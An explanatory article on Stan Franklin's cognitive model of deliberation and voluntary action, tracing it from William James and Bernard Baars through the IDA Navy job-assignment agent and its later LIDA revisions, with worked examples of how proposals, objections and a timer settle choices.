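# Stan Franklin's model of deliberation and voluntary action in software agents

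## James's theory of the will and the program that implements it

Stan Franklin's model of voluntary action describes how a mind or a computer program considers several actions and then takes one. Franklin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Memphis, developed the model with colleagues around 2000. Part of it runs in IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), a program that assigns US Navy sailors to new jobs. The model's central rule comes from the American psychologist William James's ideomotor theory, which holds that the idea of an action leads to the action unless a conflicting idea stops it. Franklin took the theory from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who had reworked it as part of his own theory of consciousness.

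### The cold morning

James set out the theory in "Will", a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asked whether the bare idea of a movement's effects is enough to start the movement, or whether a further mental act, a decision or "fiat", must come in between. He answered that the idea is sometimes enough, and that these cases are the basic ones. In his examples, a man notices dust on his sleeve and brushes it off while still talking, and a diner who has finished eating goes on taking nuts and raisins from the dish. Neither makes a decision to act. James thought such episodes showed the normal process with nothing obstructing it, whereas the physiologist William Carpenter, whom he credited with the term "ideo-motor action", had treated them as curiosities.

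James's main example is getting out of bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. The sleeper knows that the day's duties will suffer and thinks of getting up, but feels how warm the bed is and how cold the room is, and stays put, perhaps for an hour. In James's own experience, he usually got up without a struggle. His thoughts wandered to something in the day ahead, and he forgot the warmth and the cold. Then the idea "I must lie here no longer" occurred to him when nothing contradicted it, and he found that he had got up. On this reading, the idea could have moved him all along, but his sharp awareness of the cold had been blocking it. James wrote that the case contained, in miniature, the data for an entire psychology of volition.

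James concluded that every mental representation of a movement starts that movement to some extent, and starts it fully unless an antagonistic representation is present at the same time. People watching a billiard ball, for example, make slight movements of the arm. Someone who imagines crooking a finger while keeping it straight will feel it tingle, but the finger stays still because the person is also thinking of it staying still. Blocking a movement therefore needs no special act of will either, since the presence of the opposing idea is enough.

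Deliberation is what happens when the conflict lasts. One idea is the idea of an act, some of the other considerations present to consciousness block it, and others favour it. James called these considerations the reasons or motives of the eventual decision. The process can run for weeks, with motives that seemed urgent yesterday looking feeble today and recovering tomorrow. Two further motives bear only on when to stop. Impatience with hesitation pushes a person to take whichever course happens to be vivid at the time, and dread of the irrevocable holds the person back. (IDA has a counterpart to the first, a timer that shortens as a decision drags on.)

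James described several ways in which deliberation ends. Often the reasons settle the matter, typically once the person sees that the case belongs to a familiar class for which they already have a policy. Sometimes an outside accident decides it, or an inner impulse, or a sudden change of mood brought on by grief or fear. In the last type, the person keeps both alternatives in view and feels the effort of giving one up. James thought such decisions rare, but they led him to the part of the chapter that fits least easily with his example of getting out of bed on a cold morning. An exhausted sailor on a wreck has to keep pumping. Thoughts of his sore hands and of sleep come readily, but he has to make an effort to keep thinking of the sea that will drown him. James concluded that effort of attention is "the essential phenomenon of will". A person holds the difficult idea steady until it fills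 the mind, and the movement then follows by the ordinary ideomotor route. But he added that people sometimes consent to an act while opposing thoughts are still present, so consent must be something more than undivided attention, and he admitted that he could not analyse it further.

James's theory combines a nearly mechanical rule, that unopposed ideas turn into acts, with an effort of attention that can keep an idea from being displaced. In *IDA on Will*, Franklin (2002) credits James with the view that people act on any idea for an action that comes to mind unless it provokes an opposing idea or a counter-proposal. The software procedure he then describes implements this rule but not the effort of attention.

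### Baars and the global workspace

Baars revived James's theory almost a century after James's chapter appeared. In *A New Ideomotor Theory of Voluntary Control*, Baars (1992) blamed the gap on behaviorism and logical positivism, which had led psychologists to nearly stop studying the will. He first stated a modern ideomotor theory in a 1987 chapter, *What Is Conscious in the Control of Action?*, and gave the full version in chapter 7 of his book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (Baars, 1988).

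The book's main subject is global workspace theory. Baars pictures the mind as a large collection of specialised, unconscious processors, each good at one narrow job such as checking grammar or controlling a group of muscles. The global workspace gives them an easy way to share information, which they otherwise lack. It holds very little at a time, but its contents are broadcast to all the processors at once, and this makes them conscious. Only the processors that can use the message respond.

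James's rule fits this design without much forcing. Baars broke the rule into five hypotheses:

- A brief conscious image of the goal starts the action.
- Competing images or intentions can drive that image out of consciousness.
- The detailed control of the action stays unconscious. (Most people believe that the muscles that move their fingers are in the hand. They are in the forearm.)
- The moment of release, James's fiat, may be conscious, especially when the timing is not routine.
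- Without effective competition, the goal executes by default.

James gave no mechanism for the opposition, but Baars proposed one. Because the goal image reaches every processor, any processor that detects a fault in it can send up a competing message and keep the image from lasting long enough to trigger the act. Baars called this editing. He concluded that a voluntary action is one whose conscious parts have survived such checks. A slip of the tongue is an action that ran before the checks could catch it. Baars acknowledged that James could not have explained it this way, because James resisted the idea of unconscious mental processes.

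Slips also helped Baars distinguish voluntary from involuntary action. A speaker who blurts out "our queer old Dean" for "our dear old Queen" and then repeats the phrase to amuse the room makes the same sounds twice, but only the second utterance is voluntary. *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* (1993) argues that volition is a property of the control system that guides behavior, and that visible behavior alone does not reveal it. If Baars is right, determining whether IDA chose a job offer voluntarily requires examining how the program arrived at it, because the printed offer is not enough to tell.

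Baars and his colleagues induced slips of the tongue in the laboratory by priming speakers with lists of similar word pairs. Slips that broke a rule, for instance by producing nonsense words or bad syntax, occurred less often than closely matched slips that obeyed the rules, and some rates fell to zero. In a task designed to elicit sexual slips, speakers' skin conductivity, a standard index of surprise, rose even on trials where they avoided the slip, so something had evidently caught the error before they said it. The theory requires the faulty speech plan to have been conscious, but Baars conceded that these experiments could not establish whether it ever was, so they support editing better than they support editing through consciousness.

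Ellen Langer and Lois Imber taught people a simple letter code. People could still report the steps after coding two sentences, but not after six. The researchers then labelled some of them "assistant" and some "boss" for an unrelated task, and retested everyone on the code. Assistants who had practised until the code was automatic made four times as many errors as before and took 40 percent longer. Assistants with less practice did as well as bosses. Baars inferred that people who lose conscious access to a skill also lose the ability to check their own performance, and so are easily misled about it. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment concerns monitoring and offers little evidence on whether a conscious image starts the act. Baars described the overall case for the ideomotor theory as "not air-tight".

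According to *IDA on Will*, Baars argued in a later book, *In the Theater of Consciousness* (1997), that voluntary choice is the same as conscious choice. But he never supposed that people are conscious of every step in a voluntary act, and *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* limits the need for conscious access to non-routine choice points.

### IDA and the path of one item through it

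IDA automates the work of a Navy personnel agent, who has to find a sailor a new job at the end of a tour of duty and get the sailor to agree to it. According to Baars and Franklin's *How Conscious Experience and Working Memory Interact* (2003), this work involves satisfying constraints, working out dates, choosing voluntarily among actions and negotiating with the sailor in natural language. Franklin's *Building Life-Like "Conscious" Software Agents* (2000) acknowledges the Office of Naval Research's support for the research. Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG) defines an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. IDA's agenda came from its designers. The name IDA refers to both a running program and a larger conceptual model of the mind, and by Franklin's account the program includes most but not all of the model.

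In this literature, a "conscious" software agent is one that implements global workspace theory. Franklin usually put the word "conscious" in quotation marks, and his papers do not claim that such an agent is sentient, meaning that it feels anything. In his abstract *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he states that IDA has the mechanisms the theory prescribes and asks whether the program is truly conscious, but he does not answer. He notes that IDA has no self, adds that he believes one could be built in, and ends by asking how anyone would support or deny the claim.

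IDA's counterpart to one of Baars's processors is the codelet, a small piece of code that does one narrow job, often after waiting for the right conditions. Suppose a sailor writes that she wants a post near Norfolk. The program's perception module extracts this preference and places it in working memory, which holds current data. Most of this data is never processed further. According to *IDA on Will*, whether the preference is depends on an attention codelet, which watches for one kind of information and tries to bring it to "consciousness".

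An attention codelet that watches for location preferences detects the new entry. It gathers the information codelets that carry the relevant facts (who the sailor is, which place she named), and together they form a coalition. Other attention codelets have formed coalitions around other matters, such as an approaching deadline. Each codelet has an activation, a number for its current strength. The coalition with the highest average activation wins, so size alone gives no advantage.

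The system then broadcasts the contents of the winning coalition to every codelet, which is Franklin's functional counterpart of becoming conscious. Most codelets do nothing with the broadcast, but behavior codelets whose conditions match it set up a behavior stream, a structured group of behaviors that serve a goal. They fill in the stream's blanks with details from the broadcast, so that a general routine for finding jobs in a given place becomes a routine for finding jobs near Norfolk, and they activate its behaviors. These join the behavior net, where links pass activation among the behaviors currently possible. The net selects the most appropriate behavior, and that behavior's codelets carry it out. The result may put something new into working memory, and the process starts again.

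In Franklin's mapping to Baars's vocabulary, codelets are processors, behaviors are goal contexts, and behavior streams are goal context hierarchies. The model matches James's account less closely. James warned readers against imagining a "fabulous warfare of separate agents" called ideas. He thought a person who is deliberating has a single complex thought, which includes both alternatives and the fact that they exclude each other. IDA instead follows Baars on how much can be conscious at once. It broadcasts one coalition at a time, so a proposal and an objection to it have to go out in turn. James did allow that brain processes might be agents, and Franklin compared codelets to groups of neurons, so IDA's many small competing programs are compatible with James's view.

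### Automatic, consciously mediated and voluntary action

Franklin's group distinguishes three ways of arriving at an action, which driving can illustrate. One is automatic action, as when a practised driver changes gear without attending to any of the hand and foot movements involved. The CCRG glossary defines an automatized action as one that requires no information from the environment. Its example is walking in an adult animal, which is mostly automatized.

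The same driver comes to a junction on the way to work and turns left. Seeing the junction influences her action, but she does not consider whether to turn. Franklin called this consciously mediated action selection, in which an unconscious process uses conscious information to select the action. The sailor's request for Norfolk led IDA to search for jobs in this way. IDA selects the great majority of its actions like this, and Franklin thought that people, too, select most of theirs without conscious choice.

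*IDA on Will* defines an action as voluntary if the agent consciously deliberated on taking it. Being conscious of the action's results is not enough. For example, a driver planning an unfamiliar trip acts voluntarily in Franklin's sense when they compare the motorway with the coast road, consider the traffic on one and the extra hour on the other, and settle on a route.

Franklin's category of voluntary action is narrower than James's. James's example of the simplest kind of volition was a man brushing dust from his sleeve. By Franklin's test this is at most consciously mediated, because the man never considered whether to do it. Baars would presumably side with James, because Baars requires only that the goal was conscious and that unconscious systems had time to object. So Franklin took James's rule for all willed movement and applied it only to deliberate choice. In IDA, the "idea" is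 a proposal to offer a sailor a particular job. If nothing opposes the proposal, the act that follows is marking that job as one to offer.

Voluntary choice in IDA uses the machinery described above. A broadcast carries each proposal and objection to the rest of the system, which responds through the behavior net. A voluntary choice is therefore a series of consciously mediated actions, with additional codelets that make the proposals, raise the objections and keep time.

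### The papers

Franklin's main statement of this design is "Deliberation and Voluntary Action in 'Conscious' Software Agents", published in the journal *Neural Network World* in 2000 (volume 10, pages 505 to 521). According to the group's publication list, CCRG's *Papers*, Franklin presented the general architecture in Groningen and Birmingham that spring, and *Building Life-Like "Conscious" Software Agents* dates from the same year. "Automating Human Information Agents" and a conference paper with Ravikumar Kondadadi on deliberative decision making followed in 2001. Aregahegn Negatu and Franklin published a paper on the action selection mechanism in 2002, and "IDA: A Conscious Artifact?" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2003.

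The overlap among these papers is useful because Franklin restated the voluntary procedure for different readers. *IDA on Will* is the most combative restatement. Franklin wrote it in response to a review of Daniel Wegner's *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). Wegner, a psychologist, argued in the book that the experience of willing an act does not cause it. Franklin's essay refers to the 2000 paper for the mechanisms and treats them as a source of "hopefully testable" hypotheses about how people choose.

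The group later added learning to IDA and called the result LIDA. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) presents LIDA as both a set of computational tools and a model of human cognition, still based on Baars's global workspace theory.

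## How IDA builds and compares job assignments

The Navy has about 280 personnel agents, called detailers, according to Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003). Each detailer looks after a community of sailors who share a small set of jobs and a narrow range of pay grades. Most communities have 500 to 2,500 members and up to four detailers. IDA's community is aircraft technicians.

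A detailer has to fill the Navy's vacancies with qualified people, follow its policies (Franklin counted about ninety in 2001 and about sixty in 2003), hold down moving costs and give sailors what they want where possible. These aims conflict, so there is usually no single right job. IDA first creates a set of workable scenarios and then chooses among them. Franklin calls both steps "deliberation". CMattie, an earlier program from his group that composed and emailed weekly seminar announcements, didn't need deliberation because its behavior net could handle its narrow job.

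### From the email to a shortlist

Most exchanges begin when a sailor emails IDA to ask for reassignment, giving a name, social security number and pay grade. Many sailors also state a preference for a place, a type of equipment, training or a particular job. If a sailor has not written and their current tour ends well within nine months, IDA writes first.

IDA interprets sailors' messages without parsing their grammar. Its language module adapts the design of Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that finds analogies between strings of letters. IDA has codelets that each recognise one kind of text, such as a pay grade or the name of a base. It uses a network of stored knowledge about Navy jobs to help interpret what they find, and templates to help build and check a reading of the whole message. This is enough because the messages fall into a few dozen types with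 fairly predictable contents.

Suppose that the sailor who wants a post near Norfolk is an aircraft technician. IDA uses her name and number to find her personnel record and copies the relevant items into working memory. It then searches the Navy's list of vacancies. This first, coarse search applies hard constraints, which are conditions a job must meet to be considered, and returns a short list of candidate jobs. It would exclude a vacancy for a cook, for example, no matter how close the job was to Norfolk.

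### The score

IDA's constraint satisfaction module then gives each remaining job a fitness score:

F(job) = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Each fᵢ is a function that rates the job on one issue or policy, such as moving costs or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty. The weight wᵢ is that issue's importance relative to the others. The module multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results to get F, which measures how well one job suits one sailor at one time.

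An invented example with two jobs and three issues shows how much the comparison depends on the weights. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a high rating for moving costs means the move is cheap.

| Issue | Weight | Norfolk job | San Diego job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor's preferred place | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving costs | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sea duty after shore duty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The Norfolk job scores 0.72 and the San Diego job 0.47. If the Navy cared more about its rotation policy than about the sailor's wishes, and the first and last weights were swapped, Norfolk would score 0.57 and San Diego 0.77, even though the facts about the two jobs would be the same.

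In a weighted sum, a good rating on one issue can make up for a bad rating on another. That suits preferences and costs, which people trade against each other, but not a rule that allows no exceptions, because a job that broke the rule could still get the highest score. This is a good reason to apply the hard constraints before scoring.

The weights should reflect how detailers make these trade-offs. Franklin explains what the weights mean but not how the designers chose their values. His group did study ways of learning from detailers' decisions. CCRG's publication list includes an evolutionary approach to job assignment from 2000 and work from 2002 on neural networks for IDA's constraint satisfaction. Kelemen, Franklin and Liang compared several methods in *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents* (2005). Logistic regression computes a weighted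 sum much like F and turns it into a probability. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network whose intermediate layers can represent interactions between issues. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates one class of cases from another, and they also tried a version in which the boundary can curve.

According to their abstract, the perceptron and the support vector machine gave "highly accurate classification and encouraging prediction". The abstract has no error rates, so readers cannot tell from it how often the learned decisions agreed with a detailer's. Both methods can represent more than a weighted sum. If detailers ignore moving costs when a vacancy is urgent but count them when it is routine, for example, no single weight for moving costs would capture that. The success of these more flexible methods is weak evidence that detailers' judgments have some structure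 of this kind, since there are no comparable figures for logistic regression.

Kelemen and colleagues also describe detailers' decisions as subjective and indeterminate. If two detailers would send the same sailor to different jobs, no formula can match both choices. IDA's rate of agreement with detailers would therefore mean little unless we also knew how often detailers agree with one another.

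### Scenarios and gaps

A job can score well and still be impossible, for instance if the ship sails before the sailor could reach it. IDA therefore takes the highest-scoring job and builds a scenario for it in working memory. The scenario is a dated sequence of events in which the sailor leaves the current post, takes some leave, travels, perhaps attends a training course, and arrives at the new post. IDA compares the arrival date with the period in which the job needs someone. The gap is 0 if the sailor arrives within that period, and it grows by one for each month the sailor is early or late.

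In another invented case, the Norfolk job has an arrival window of 1 June to 31 July. The sailor is due 30 days of leave and needs 4 days of travel and 60 days of training, a total of 94 days. IDA first tries a departure on 1 May. The sailor would then arrive on 3 August, in the first month after the window, so the gap is 1. If that is unacceptable, IDA starts again with another date. If she left on 1 April, she would arrive on 4 July, within the window, so the gap would be 0. IDA may give up on a job after several failed attempts.

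Ordinary scheduling code could have counted back 94 days from 31 July and found at once that she must leave by 28 April. IDA instead tries a date, looks at the result and tries another, which is slower but much more like what a person with a calendar does. Real cases are also harder than this one because some courses start on a fixed date, so a sailor who left a month earlier might just wait an extra month for the course to begin.

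IDA values a scenario by the gap and by the costs of moving and training. Moving costs can therefore count twice, once in the fitness score and again here, and Franklin describes no correction for this. The repetition may be harmless, since people also reconsider the price of a move at different stages of a decision, but it means that the weight on moving costs in the fitness score understates their influence on the outcome.

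Once working memory holds at least one successful scenario, IDA can begin to choose which job or jobs to offer. It then emails the sailor, who may accept, ask for a different job or base, or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. If the sailor proposes a specific job, IDA scores it and builds a scenario for it in the same way before answering. A negotiation may take half a dozen messages. If it fails, IDA assigns a job without the sailor's agreement, an outcome the Navy wants to keep rare.

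### Why IDA broadcasts each step

Little of this work seems to need anything like consciousness. A few lines of ordinary code could fetch a record, add up weighted ratings and count days on a calendar. But nearly every step in IDA goes through the cycle of attention codelet, broadcast, behavior net and behavior codelet. When IDA scores a job, each turn of the cycle broadcasts the rating on one issue and writes the next rating into working memory, until working memory holds the job's total. IDA builds its scenarios the same way.

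Franklin states in *An Agent Architecture Potentially Capable of Robust Autonomy* (2001) that IDA should use its "consciousness" wherever a human detailer would be conscious in the same situation. He gives the example of reading a personnel record. IDA could collect every item it needs from the record with a single behavior stream and no broadcasts. But after watching detailers work and questioning them, the researchers concluded that detailers become conscious of each item individually, so IDA has to broadcast each item too.

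Franklin held that every design decision in a program like IDA amounts to a hypothesis about how human minds work, and the rule makes some of these hypotheses quite specific. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, Baars and colleagues, 2005) proposes that people go through five to ten of these cycles a second. If a detailer rated ten jobs on eight issues, one value per cycle as IDA does, the ratings alone would take 8 to 16 seconds. An experimenter could compare that with the time detailers really take.

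Broadcasting also has practical uses, because it stores the item in IDA's memory of recent events and lets any codelet respond. If the record showed an expired qualification, for example, a suitable behavior codelet could start a search for a course, even though IDA was only reading the record at the time. But letting any codelet respond matters most when something unexpected turns up, and reading a personnel record is about as routine as IDA's work gets. In global workspace theory, consciousness handles new or difficult situations that unconscious routines cannot manage, and Franklin acknowledged that IDA would normally meet only new instances of routine situations. The main reason to broadcast every item is therefore to model human detailers faithfully, and much less to improve assignments.

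The evidence for that fidelity is weak. Detailers read records all day, and Franklin and colleagues point out that practice tends to make a skill less conscious. An experienced detailer may take in half a record at a glance, and a researcher's question about a particular item may be what makes the detailer conscious of it. The scoring is even harder to defend on these grounds. A detailer may well notice that a move would be expensive, but few are likely to be aware of a separate numerical rating for each issue, and Franklin's example from the interviews concerns only items in the record.

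This broadcasting also uses computing power. In 2003 Franklin reported that IDA needed the most powerful processor generally available and nearly all the memory a desktop workstation could hold. Broadcasting probably accounted for only part of this, because IDA also had to run its language, memory and action selection modules.

### Development and testing

In 2001 IDA's design was largely finished and a first, partial version was running. Franklin expected IDA to be hard to evaluate because the Navy had no established procedure for evaluating human detailers, and his group was still planning the evaluation. He also doubted that the "consciousness" mechanism alone would let IDA handle a kind of message its designers had not foreseen. They had used a collection of real messages to work out a large but finite flow chart of message types and replies. IDA would need at least an attention codelet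 to notice a message outside the chart and a behavior stream to deal with it.

By 2003 IDA could do everything a detailer does except write the final orders. The original plan was to add that step and then adapt IDA to each community of sailors. Two years into the five-year project, however, the Navy decided it wanted a separate software agent for every command and for each of its more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin's group finished IDA as a source of technology for the new system and never used it for real assignments. Franklin acknowledged that IDA therefore had no exchanges with sailors actually looking for new jobs. In the tests he describes, human detailers played the sailors.

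Detailers know what sailors ask for and how they argue, so they were sensible stand-ins for sailors. They could show whether IDA understood a request and replied with a plausible offer. But they would not have to relocate for the job, and they knew what information a detailer needs, which real sailors often may not. Franklin describes a typical correspondence but gives no number of trials, success rate or comparison with the offers a detailer would have made.

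Two years later Franklin and colleagues wrote that IDA was running and "has matched the performance of the Navy's human detailers". They gave no figures and cited no evaluation to support this. CCRG's publication list has no title about such a comparison, although a paper on another subject could contain one. Performance could mean the choice of job, the share of sailors who accept an offer, the cost of the moves or the range of tasks completed, and the lack of a Navy procedure for judging detailers makes it harder to tell which. The claim may be true, but nobody else can check it from what IDA's developers published.

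Even well-documented agreement between IDA and detailers would reveal little about IDA's voluntary choices. Kelemen and colleagues write that the constraint satisfaction module provides "the bulk of the decision making process", so IDA might agree with detailers mostly because its scores are good. Researchers could test this by removing the competition between proposals and objections, having IDA offer the highest-scoring job with an acceptable gap, and checking whether it agreed with detailers less often. Franklin's account of the tests with detailers includes no such comparison. Even if the competition led to better offers, that alone would not show that people choose in the same way. Showing that would require evidence about the order and timing of detailers' thoughts, but Franklin and colleagues claim only that the model as a whole is qualitatively consistent with experiments.

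## How proposals, objections and a timer settle a choice

IDA chooses among the jobs with workable scenarios by using proposals and a timer, rather than simply taking the job with the highest fitness score. Several attention codelets, the proposers, each put forward a job. Another codelet, the timekeeper, accepts a proposal if it goes unopposed for long enough.

### From a proposal to an offer

Each proposer has its own pattern of preferences, a set of weights on issues such as the job's priority, the moving costs, the gap and the fitness score. In Franklin's example, a proposer puts great weight on low moving costs, some on fitness and little on the rest. It might propose the second job on the list because that job has low moving costs and a good fitness score, despite its low priority and a sizable gap. Moving costs would then count a third time, since they already counted in the fitness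 score and the scenario.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. A proposer picks a job according to its preferences.
2. It forms a coalition that carries information about itself and the job, and the coalition competes for broadcast.
3. If the coalition wins, the broadcast informs the timekeeper, which waits for a set time.
4. If another proposer broadcasts an objection or proposes a different job during the wait, the timekeeper does not mark the first job.
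5. If the wait ends without either, the timekeeper marks the job as one to offer.

The job is chosen if no opposition arrives before the timer runs out. It doesn't need a majority among the proposers or a minimum score. This is James's rule, except that a definite time limit replaces his vaguer condition that nothing contradicts the idea. Because opposition counts only when broadcast, the job could be chosen despite a codelet's good objection if that codelet lost the competition to a coalition about something else.

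The list of jobs can grow while IDA is choosing. If a job meets an objection and no proposer suggests another, IDA keeps building scenarios and may find a job that no proposer opposes.

### Safeguards against endless alternation

Two proposers with different preferences could alternate indefinitely. One proposes the cheap job, the other proposes the high-priority job, and the first proposes the cheap job again. A proposal and an objection could alternate in the same way.

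Franklin describes three safeguards. Each time a codelet proposes the same job, it has less activation and so is less likely to win the next competition for broadcast. The timekeeper also "loses patience", waiting less time as the process goes on. Finally, a metacognitive module, which monitors the program's own processing, could intervene if the first two measures failed.

IDA probably relied on the first two safeguards. Franklin adds that the third exists "in principle", but his paper, which leaves out modules that his group had not yet implemented, does not describe it. *IDA on Will* mentions only the first two.

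Falling activation and a shorter timer work against objections as well as rival proposals. An objector that repeats itself loses activation and has less time to get its next objection broadcast. It can therefore lose even if no other codelet has addressed its reason for objecting.

### An invented contest

Suppose that job A has high priority for the Navy and job B involves a cheap move. One proposer favours A and another favours B. Each proposer's answer to the other takes 7 ticks (a tick is an arbitrary unit of time) to be broadcast. The timekeeper waits 10 ticks after the first proposal and cuts the wait by a fifth with each new proposal. For simplicity, the example assumes that falling activation does not slow the answers.

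| Tick | Job proposed | Waiting time | End of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | A | 8 | 15 |
| 14 | B | 6.4 | 20.4 |

A's proposer could respond again at tick 21, but the wait ends at 20.4, so the timekeeper marks B. If A's proposer had acted first, the jobs in the table would swap places and A would win at tick 20.4. The costs and priorities of the two jobs are the same in both cases.

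Going second can be an advantage. If the timekeeper cut the wait by 15 percent instead of 20, the waits would be 10, 8.5, 7.2 and 6.1 ticks. The fourth proposal would then stand, and the proposer that went second would win. A small difference in speed can also decide the outcome. With the original 20 percent cut, if A's proposer needed 6 ticks to answer and B's still needed 7, A would win whichever job came up first.

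So order and timing can settle the choice without any overall comparison of A with B. Each proposer has weighed the jobs by its own preferences, but the procedure has no step for weighing a saving in moving costs against a gain in priority. The fitness score includes that kind of trade-off, but here it is only one of the issues a proposer may weigh.

A job's merits could still affect the choice if proposers started with more activation for jobs that suited them very well, since they would then tend to answer faster and persist for longer. Franklin does not specify, in his account of the procedure, how a proposer gets its initial activation. Even with such a link, the contest would compare how strongly two codelets favoured their jobs, each by its own standard, rather than compare the jobs themselves.

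For the Navy, this means that two sailors with identical records and the same vacancies could get different offers. The harm might be small, since both jobs would already have passed the hard constraints and the scenario stage. The effect may even make the procedure a better model of people, because it predicts that the order in which options come to mind can change what someone chooses. But in the example, the direction of the effect depends on the exact waiting times. Without values for these, a finding that the first option usually won would not count for or against the model.

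### The orange juice example

In LIDA, Franklin's group kept the timekeeper but changed the other participants and what happens when time runs out. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* replaces James's example of a cold morning with thirst, because people now heat their homes. A thirsty person thinks of drinking orange juice, then objects that it is too sweet. The person considers a beer instead, but it is too early in the day. The person then thinks that orange juice is more nutritious, and chooses it when no further objection comes up.

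Wallach, Franklin and Allen assign each of these thoughts to an attention codelet. Proposers bring up the juice and the beer. Objectors, which are now separate from proposers, bring up the sweetness and the hour, and a supporter brings up the nutrition. The paper credits James with all three roles, although James treated motives for and against an act as parts of one complex thought.

Broadcasting the first proposal activates a template in LIDA's procedural memory, its store of possible actions. The template produces a behavior stream for deliberating. The first behavior creates the timekeeper and writes the proposal into working memory, where objectors and supporters can detect it.

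From then on, an objection stops and resets the timer, and a supporter or a new proposal restarts it. Each restart allows a little less time. In the example, the idea of juice starts the timer and the objection to its sweetness stops it. The idea of beer starts it again, the objection about the hour stops it, and the thought about nutrition starts it for the last time. This supporter puts the juice back under consideration by giving another reason for it, without answering the objection to its sweetness.

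When the timer runs out in LIDA, the proposed action enters the behavior net with extra activation from the deliberation and competes with the agent's other possible actions. It will most likely win, but a crisis can displace it. If a pan catches fire, for example, the person will deal with the fire before pouring the juice. In IDA, the timekeeper itself marks the proposed job as chosen. LIDA therefore weakens James's rule slightly, since an unopposed idea becomes a strong candidate for action but may still lose.

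The safeguards are mostly unchanged. Objectors and supporters now lose activation each time they reach broadcast, just as proposers do. A metacognitive process could also decide that the deliberation had gone on long enough and pick an alternative, but Wallach, Franklin and Allen state that nobody had yet implemented such a process.

Supporters probably entered the model between 2003 and 2010. Franklin's accounts from 2002 and 2003 have proposers, objections and a timekeeper but no supporters. In those accounts, a job that meets an objection comes back only when a codelet proposes it again. The 2010 paper cites Franklin's 2000 article for the whole procedure, but this does not show that the original design included supporters.

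### How support can delay a proposal

In the 2010 version, support for a proposal can delay its adoption, which the designers presumably did not want. When an objection has stopped the timer, a supporter helps by starting it again, as in the orange juice example. But if a supporter reaches broadcast while the timer is still running, the timer restarts under the stated rule, and the proposal loses the time already counted.

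If the timer started at 10 ticks and a restart allows 8, a supporter that arrives at tick 6 moves the end of the wait from tick 10 to tick 14. This gives objectors four more ticks to respond, so the proposal could do better without support. Support would bring the decision forward only if it arrived within the first 2 ticks.

Wallach, Franklin and Allen suggest that support helps partly by keeping the proposal in consciousness longer, so that more time comes off the timer. This is partly plausible, because an objection cannot be broadcast while a supporter is being broadcast. But the explanation requires the timer to keep running during the supporter's broadcast, and their rule restarts it. Each restart shortens later waits, so a supporter might speed up a long deliberation even while delaying the current proposal, though rival proposals would benefit too.

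The simplest repair would be to let a supporter restart a stopped timer and leave a running one alone.

### Revisions in 2016 and 2021

*A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016) describes something close to this repair. In its example, a thirsty agent considers having a beer. The objection that it is too early turns the timer off, and the supporting thought that it is not that early turns it back on. The tutorial does not describe what support does to a timer that is already running.

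They also give each proposal its own timer. With a single timer, it was unclear how the thought about nutrition could restart the timer for juice when the last proposal had been beer. Separate timers remove this problem, but the tutorial does not specify whether the first timer stops when a rival proposal starts its own. If both keep running, a rival no longer counts as opposition. In the contest between A and B, B would win at tick 10 even though A's proposer had answered at tick 7.

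The tutorial makes two further changes. First, deliberation must win a competition in the behavior net, because a conscious option such as having a beer may also activate behaviors that carry it out directly. If one of those wins, the agent gets the beer without deliberating. Second, an option that survives until its timer runs out becomes a goal, which the agent must then find a way to achieve.

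*Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents* (Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, 2021) addresses where objections and support come from. In IDA, each proposer simply has its preferences, but in this version other codelets can build objections and support during deliberation, using the agent's long-term intentions and the story it has formed about its own life. Learning can also supply objections and support. For example, a novice chess player who has learned that knights do badly at the edge of the board acquires an attention codelet that can raise an objection when the player considers such a move.

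The longest example concerns a parent who gets an email saying that their son's favourite action figure is back in stock. The parent wants to be more loving than their own parents were, which supports buying the toy. But the parent has also resolved not to buy from companies that exploit their workers. This resolution becomes an objection that stops the timer, and buying the toy is no longer under consideration.

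The last step goes further than the general rule. An objection stops the timer, but a supporter can restart it, so a single objection should not end a proposal. None of these versions includes a definite act of rejection. A failed proposal remains without a running timer until something revives it or the agent moves on. This fits a passing thought about a beer better than it fits a firm refusal of an offer someone has considered, although an agent could presumably treat "do not buy the toy" as a proposal of its own.

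Kronsted and colleagues also restart the timer with less time when a supporter appears. If "less" means less than was left on the timer, support always brings the decision closer, which removes the difficulty with the 2010 version. The difficulty remains if it means only less than the previous full wait.

The model adds a further step for goals that the agent cannot achieve at once, such as getting a doctorate. After deliberation settles on the goal, the behavior net must select a separate behavior that commits the agent to it. A later broadcast of the commitment allows the agent's memory systems to store it.

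The 2021 version appears to be CCRG's latest. The newest entries in the group's publication list date from 2023, and no title from 2022 or 2023 refers to voluntary decisions.

### Moral decisions

Wallach, Franklin and Allen designed the 2010 version partly to show that an agent could make many moral decisions with the same machinery it uses to choose a drink. In their main example, an employee who is used to Photoshop at work feels the urge to copy it onto a home computer. A proposer suggests copying it. Because the employee associates copying with stealing, the proposal retrieves from long-term memory the rule against stealing, and an objector uses the rule to stop the timer. A supporter replies that most of the work would benefit the company, which owns the software. The next objection is that the employee would also use it for personal projects.

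Moral rules need no special module because objectors and supporters can both appeal to them. Deliberation usually starts when a new situation does not match anything the agent already knows how to handle. After many similar cases, the agent may learn a general rule against copying software without a licence, linked to unpleasant feelings. This rule can then keep proposers from suggesting the copy.

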